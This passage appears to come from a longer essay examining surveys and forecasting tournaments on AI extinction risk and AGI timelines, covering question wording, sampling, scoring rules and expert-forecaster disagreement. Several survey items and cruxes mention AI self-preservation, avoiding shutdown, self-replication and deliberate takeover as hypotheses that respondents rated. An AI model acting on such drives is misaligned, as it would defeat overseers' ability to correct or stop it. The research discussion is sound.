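The second of these arguments is the strongest, because people who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to fill in a survey out of concern about it. However, it doesn't account for people who declined because they disapprove of such research. Grace knew of a few, and when AI Impacts asked refusers for their reasons in 2024, two of the twelve who replied gave a reason of this kind. If there are many more such people, the true median could be lower than 5%. Selection could also make the forecast dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

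AI Impacts asked about timelines in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Doing every occupation should be no harder than doing every task, so a gap of almost 70 years is strange. Grace and colleagues could not explain it, but they note that people answering the second question had first considered when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers, which may have made them more cautious.

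Opinion has probably moved since then. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", presents the 2024 results. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so opinion may have changed less than the figures.

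### Why the leaders' numbers are so different

The Summit's median risk estimate was five times the AI researchers' median, while its mean was only about twice theirs. Half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less, but a sizeable minority gave far higher estimates, which raised their mean. The lowest estimate in the Summit's published results was the same as the AI researchers' median.

| | Summit attendees | AI researchers, first question |
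|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | October 2023 |
| Respondents | 59 | 1,321 |
| Causes included | any | AI only |
| Deadline | 2100 | none |
| Median | 25% | 5% |
| Mean | 34% | 16% |

Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The Summit question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, which should raise its figures. It also had a deadline, which should lower them, but probably not by much, because the AI researchers' median was the same with a 100-year limit as without one. The AI researchers were also asked about disempowerment "similarly" severe to extinction, whereas Summit attendees could count milder forms.

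That last difference may be important. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median 4.75% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists had much the same interests as the Summit's attendees, but their figure for extinction alone was about a fifth of the Summit's 25%. Although the group was tiny and answered before ChatGPT came out, its answers suggest that much of the 25% may represent futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens.

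The difference in dates probably explains less of the gap in risk. The AI researchers' median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought the subject to public attention, so a fivefold rise by 2026 would be surprising. The newer survey that Sandle describes gives some reason to think the median may have risen somewhat.

The choice of people could account for nearly all of the difference between the Summit's estimates and those of AI researchers. If a summit had invited only the more worried half of the AI researchers who answered the first question, its mean estimate would have been between 27% and 32%, and its median between 19% and 24%. These ranges follow from the published mean and spread, because the other half all gave between 0% and 5%. They are close to the real Summit's mean of 34% and median of 25%. Summits don't select people by their p(doom), but people who make a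 career of preventing catastrophe are already selected in a similar way, and that selection wouldn't have to be very strong to produce the Summit's figures.

A self-selected audience at Harvard gave even higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, attendees answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' first one. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The question covered only AI, so other causes of extinction can't explain why their answers were so much higher than the AI researchers'. But the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" AI development and offered bands instead of letting people give any number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to who attended.

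Differences in the questions and survey dates matter much more for timelines. The Summit's date of 2033 is 14 years before the AI researchers' 2047, but AI Impacts got the later date by combining two ways of asking. Half of its respondents named the year by which they saw a given probability, as Summit attendees did, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. The first method produced a 50% date 17 years away, around 2040, and the second a date 34 years away. Using only the first method reduces the gap to about seven years. Two other differences could easily account for the rest. The AI researchers' milestone was harder to reach, because it required machines to do every task and not just the work of 90% of roles. They also answered more than two years earlier, when forecasts were moving quickly, and their combined date had come forward by 13 years since the 2022 survey.

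However, the Summit's definition is about roles in the economy, so full automation of labour is arguably the better match, which makes the gap 83 years. The difference between 90% of roles and every occupation might explain some of that gap, if people expect a few jobs to remain unautomated for generations. Safety leaders expect AGI either slightly sooner than other AI researchers or most of a century sooner, depending on the milestone.

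The larger group is less selected than the leaders, but that doesn't automatically make it more accurate, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging the leaders' answers. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general, and that their answers differ so widely that few can be close to the truth. Organisers could easily remove much of the remaining uncertainty by asking attendees of the next Summit the exact questions AI Impacts uses, in the same month that AI Impacts surveys the larger group.

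## How wording, sampling and scoring change the answers

Asking both groups identical questions would help because wording alone can move an answer by decades. AI Impacts measures this effect by giving random parts of its sample different versions of a question. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the forecast date by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away when people named years. It was 34 years away when they gave probabilities for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

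The fixed numbers probably act as hints. A person asked for a probability at 50 years may assume that 50 years is a sensible time to wait, and reserve some probability for it. The calculation differs too. Suppose a respondent gives 20% for 10 years, 40% for 20 and 80% for 50. The respondent hasn't named a 50% date, so AI Impacts fits a curve through the three points and reads off a date between 20 and 50 years away.

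The same gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2023 forecast was that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". The version that asks about fixed periods usually produces later dates, so it probably did worse here, but one early result can't show which version is better in general.

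The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is larger still, at more than sixty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides the list of jobs that respondents considered first. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations". Or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when someone could build them. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the list of jobs by omitting it for a random half of respondents.

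### A question that people answered backwards

A change in wording explains almost all of one apparent shift in the LessWrong census. In 2023, a question headed "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)" asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The mean answer was 57.6%. In 2024, after Screwtape fixed the question, it was 38.7%. Anyone who compared the two figures under their shared heading would conclude that members had become much less worried.

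Most people in 2023 presumably gave the chance of survival, as the text asked. A 57.6% chance of survival is a 42.4% chance of catastrophe, so the real fall in the mean from 2023 to 2024 was about four points. The median chance of catastrophe fell by a similar amount, from 35% to 30%. Even the four-point fall may come from the heading. If opinion had not changed, and about one person in six in 2023 had followed the heading and given the chance of catastrophe instead, the mean answer that year would have been 57.6%.

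Screwtape first tried to fix the question by inserting a "NOT", so that it asked for the probability that humanity would not make it to 2100 without a catastrophe. A commenter asked for a version with no negatives, and Screwtape agreed to try one while the census was open. The 2024 figure therefore probably mixes answers to two wordings.

Screwtape also ran a small experiment in 2024, splitting respondents by whether their date of birth was odd or even. One group estimated the probabilities of Donald Trump's tariffs and a set of government spending cuts separately, giving means of 36% and 23%. The other group estimated the probability that both would happen and gave 26%. Both events together can't be more likely than the cuts alone. With about a hundred people in each group, the three-point excess could be chance, but AI Impacts found the same kind of inconsistency among AI researchers.

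### Very small probabilities

Another problem with extinction questions is that most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, an employee of the institute described a survey of the public that had surprised the staff. People gave far lower chances of extinction when the form used odds, with examples of other unlikely events, than when it asked for a probability.

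A percentage box makes 1% look like the smallest reasonable answer. Someone who means "almost certainly not" may type 1, although one in a million is 0.0001%, ten thousand times smaller. Examples of long odds make small answers easier to give, but they also suggest that the answer should be tiny. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but greatly overestimate its probability once asked to think about it. A poll in which the public gives extinction a 2% chance is therefore very weak evidence that people think the chance is even one in a thousand.

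A list of preset answers can have a similar effect on specialists. The 2021 survey of the AI safety field, which produced a lower mean than Bensinger's, gave respondents a list that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger, whose own survey had a blank box for the answer, argued that such a list leads people to think low answers are normal. The list may explain some of the gap between the two surveys that the MIRI respondents don't account for.

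### Missing people, recruitment and jokes

When only a few people skip a question, we can calculate how far their answers could have moved the result. In the 2024 census, 78 of the 279 respondents gave no year for the singularity, and the median among the rest was 2040. If all 78 had named later years than everyone else, the median would be between 2040 and 2060. If they had all named earlier years, it would be between 2032 and 2040. The form let people write "N/A" if they thought a singularity too unlikely to date, but the published totals don't separate them from people who left the question blank.

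The same exercise is useless for AI Impacts' survey. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the true median could in principle be almost anything, and the organisers have to rely on arguments about who declined and why. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers. A lower response rate in one region could therefore shift the combined date by years.

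Recruitment can matter more than any of this. The website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, mostly through posts on X and its newsletter, and 421 took part. It used AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence. According to Epoch AI's analysis, half of them expected it by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' respondents had put it around 2040 even in the version of the question that produced earlier dates. Three-quarters of AI Digest's forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, while the median AI researcher gave 5%. The surveys were about a year apart, but most of the difference probably arose because people who follow a newsletter about fast AI progress tend to expect it.

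A survey's results can reflect how its respondents were recruited. In 2023 the hosts of a rationalist podcast, *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, told listeners about the LessWrong census. When the form asked which neighbouring communities people belonged to, many wrote in the podcast's name. Screwtape suspected that the announcement had caused this.

Some respondents are joking. To estimate how many, Screwtape includes an absurd question each year. In 2023 it asked for the probability that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus. The median answer was zero but the mean was 0.9%, and three of the 513 respondents accounted for more than half of that mean. Two of them were almost certain and the third answered 69.42%. In 2024 the question was whether the Earth is flat, and nobody answered above 4.2%. Jokes hardly affect a median p(doom) of 25%, but a mean of 1% for some exotic disaster could come entirely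 from a few joke answers.

Honest mistakes similarly distort the results. The 2024 form asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, and four of 261 people typed 0.5 instead of 50. Anyone who made the same mistake on the extinction question would report a hundredth of the risk they believed in. Screwtape can find these people with the coin question. Asking people directly whether they filled in the census honestly and accurately is less useful, because in both years everyone who answered that question said they had.

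### Candour

Respondents can also hesitate to report what they believe, even when they understand the question. One person who took an anonymous survey of AI safety and strategy researchers in August 2020 later described feeling "a bit odd" about giving 65% to things that many respected effective altruists would probably put at 10%. The respondent worried about making themselves or the community look weird, but gave their real estimates anyway. They had also noticed that, in two conversations with people whom high numbers might put off, they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI within ten years.

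Bensinger thinks the pressure mostly lowers public estimates. A scientist who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention comes across as sober, while one who calls it likely can seem like a crank, or may fear causing a panic. If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed statements. Another researcher compared this prediction with a collection of published estimates and found a poor fit. Bensinger's anonymous survey produced higher estimates than most signed statements, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower ones than Bensinger's. Bensinger's respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew Bensinger worked at MIRI and was very worried.

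Social pressure can push answers in either direction, depending on whom the respondent wants to impress. Anonymity reduces this pressure but gives people no reason to think hard. Forecasting tournaments do, by paying for accuracy.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports a probability *p* expects a score of 0.9*p*² + 0.1(1 − *p*)². This is smallest when *p* is 0.1, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

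The scoring rule fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster for having called it unlikely. For a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, the only expected penalty left is 0.9*p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero. A forecaster who believes the risk is 90% also does best by entering the lowest number the site allows. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* discuss a half-joking recommendation of this strategy on the forecasting site Metaculus, and one of them suspects that some forecasters take it seriously. Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, a forecaster might have to wait until 2100 to be scored.

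Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, score forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to check them against. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. If the other team's median for some catastrophe is 4%, an answer of 10% has 36 times the squared error of an answer of 5%, because it is six points out instead of one. Each forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, so doing the same should be the best way to predict that team's median.

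This works only if people expect effort from each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Three zeros win just as three careful answers do, and nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does. If they also believe that careful people will reach the same number, they can win only by doing the modelling themselves.

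Reciprocal scoring rewards people for accurately predicting one another's estimates. In a randomised test on questions with known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people paid according to what actually happened, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then asked highly accurate forecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

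The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for matching the other team even when they think the other team is wrong. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to say 5% would score best by writing 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and in communities where everyone knows the usual numbers, repeating them is an easy way to win.

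Private knowledge creates a similar problem, since a forecaster who has read an obscure but important paper gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But these chances are unlikely to be independent among people who read the same few blogs.

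The economist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards people for giving their own opinion instead. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share.

Suppose 100 people say whether they think the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. The 40 who think it is predict that 35% of the group will say yes, while the 60 who think it isn't predict 20%. The predictions differ because people tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think. If both camps know this about each other, each person can work out what to expect from either answer, assuming their own prediction is right.

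| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is above 10% | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Believes it is 10% or less | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Both groups therefore expect to score higher by telling the truth. In the end, 40% say yes, while the mean prediction was 25%. A "yes" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47, and a "no" scores −0.20. A second score penalises poor predictions. People who predicted 20% lose another 0.10, and those who predicted 35% lose less than 0.01.

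Karger and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But it rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. It also needs a large group, and a bloc of respondents can exploit it by agreeing to give the same unexpected answer. It works poorly for these communities because they publish so many polls. If everyone knows that 40% will say yes, everyone predicts 40%, both answers score ln(1), or zero, and the reward for honesty disappears.

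### The LEAP correction

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, as well as experienced forecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

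The form asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, so their answers were not probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, who noticed the error after publishing *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), compared it to election forecasts, in which a candidate whom analysts expect to get 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning.

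titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows with an example that the difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is the best answer under LEAP's squared-error scoring. If LEAP scored the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected if rapid progress doesn't happen, which the expert considers more likely.

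Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply that the expert gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Other assumptions would give different results, and many respondents probably never made the calculation. At least one experienced forecaster admitted reading the question as a request for a probability. The published 23% therefore combines answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

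The institute corrected its report to describe the figure as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who works there and helped to develop reciprocal scoring, defended the format because panellists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still count their votes and reward accurate predictions. He also objected that this was one question in a long report whose main findings had other support. titotal accepts this, and it is a fair point, but the question was also the one that came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world. titotal proposes asking for the plain probability as well, and scoring only the prediction about the panel.

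Bouchard originally objected that even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less had no scenario to choose, and may have taken the slow one as a minimum.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Short-range forecasts avoid most of these difficulties because they can be checked against what happened. The 2023 LessWrong census included a few such forecasts, and 80 people answered all of them. Their average Brier score was 0.213, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, so there was no sign that the reading had helped.

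AI Digest's survey is a better test. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
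| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two rows give a range because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. These forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else did, yet they overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks. Their forecasts of AI's effects in the world were less accurate. Public concern barely rose, and revenue was nearly twice what they predicted, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old, but mostly because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

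They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

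People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the tests have to do with real work. Both sides had more or less predicted the year's results, so neither had much reason to change its mind.

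## Why people disagree: surveys of reasons and experiments in persuasion

If people make similar forecasts for next year whether or not they expect AGI soon, their disagreement about AGI must come from something else. Researchers have looked for the source by asking specialists which claims about AI they accept, and by putting people who disagree together for weeks to see whether anyone changes their mind.

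### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey answered by 111 people who work on AI, about a tenth of those who received it. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

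Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field based the statements on objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. For seven of them, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
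| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

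Field found two loose clusters of belief. People who saw future AIs as controllable tools tended to think that we could always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw future AIs as uncontrollable agents tended to expect them to develop their own drives and to want researchers to be more careful.

The clusters overlap, though. If the same people rated every statement, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are overstated. A person can want colleagues to work on a small risk and still think that others exaggerate it.

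Safety researchers and academics differed surprisingly little on whether AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves, but far more on whether people could switch such AIs off. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

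People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People may also have been worried before they read about the risks, as with LessWrong users and the Sequences. Safety researchers learn the terms at work, and as few as seven of them could account for much of a correlation this weak.

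A vocabulary test also misses people who know an idea by another name. Half of the respondents expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence". Some sceptics also had objections that the safety literature on instrumental convergence wouldn't answer. One thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, and another was more worried about companies using AI unethically.

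Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised fears about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as a comparison. Respondents then rated the statements again. They were slightly more concerned on average, but Field couldn't show that any passage had made a difference.

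Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than the correlations are. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. The result counts against the idea that a page of Russell would persuade most sceptics, but not against the idea that months of study might.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

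The Forecasting Research Institute made a much longer attempt at persuasion, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams, 169 people took part. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

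Experts and superforecasters answered questions about existential risks and about nearer events that might bear on those risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates that both groups could accept.

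The two groups remained far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was by far the largest for AI.

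By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
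| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI progress if the four questions were independent. But an advance in language models raises all four scores at once, so the four questions together probably provide little more evidence than one or two would.

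The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster technical change in AI, where their forecasts were more accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field.

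The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Most individual forecasters did worse than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results are little help in choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates. The superforecasters clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't mean they underestimated the chance of extinction.

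### A search for cruxes

Some participants and readers blamed the way the tournament worked. One participant saw discussion tail off, and another noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about extinction from AI before. He thought even a clever person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

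In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these complaints with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended people for the concerned group.

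Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Bostrom's, since a permanent tyranny with billions of subjects and a large economy would not count.

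The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator, and sceptics could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the discussions.

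When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics and the concerned group for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of the opposing case largely matched what the other group had written. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and the concerned group replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

Estimates of extinction risk can differ widely depending on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require several conditions, even when each condition looks equally plausible. Suppose there are five conditions, each with an independent 60% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The risk is then about 8% if extinction requires all five, and about 92% if survival does. Much of the dispute is therefore about which outcome to treat as the default, and debating any single condition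 won't settle it.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 37 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of the other four. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to each question would, on average, narrow the gap between a sceptic's risk estimate and a concerned participant's.

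For the best crux, participants forecast whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AIs could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answers of a typical pair follow, under the aliases the researchers gave them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
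| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Risk estimate if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael will widen from about 23 percentage points to 30 if METR finds the abilities, and narrow to 19 if it doesn't. Because the second result is more likely, Rosenberg and colleagues expect learning the answer to narrow the gap by about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point.

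Whether to expect the gap to shrink depends on whose forecast one uses. Yael's current 22.9% is the average of Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each is, so Yael should expect the gap to stay the same on average. Only someone who, like Blake, thinks METR is less likely to find these abilities should expect it to shrink.

Some popular topics hardly affected participants' risk estimates. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate and eight would lower it. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

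A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, whatever the crux. These conditional forecasts are also shaky. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant would raise their estimate to 37% if AIs caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030. After about an hour's thought on much the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point.

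### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group's median was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

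Sceptics expected a long delay partly because they thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, as driving has, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a median 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Participants also estimated the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes over different periods. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making life so bad that people would rate it below 4 out of 10 on average.

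| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group evidently expects one dangerous transition, after which humanity will either have lost or be fairly safe, while the sceptics expect a risk that persists for centuries.

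80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' worry about the next thousand years as a thought-provoking result. The concerned group shares that worry, but the two groups disagree about extinction. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would make life very bad by 2100, and a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by then. For the concerned group, those figures were 2% and 12%. The two groups would therefore give very different advice to someone choosing between research on rogue AI and work against AI misuse.

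They would disagree less about whether to act at all. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

### An evening at Harvard

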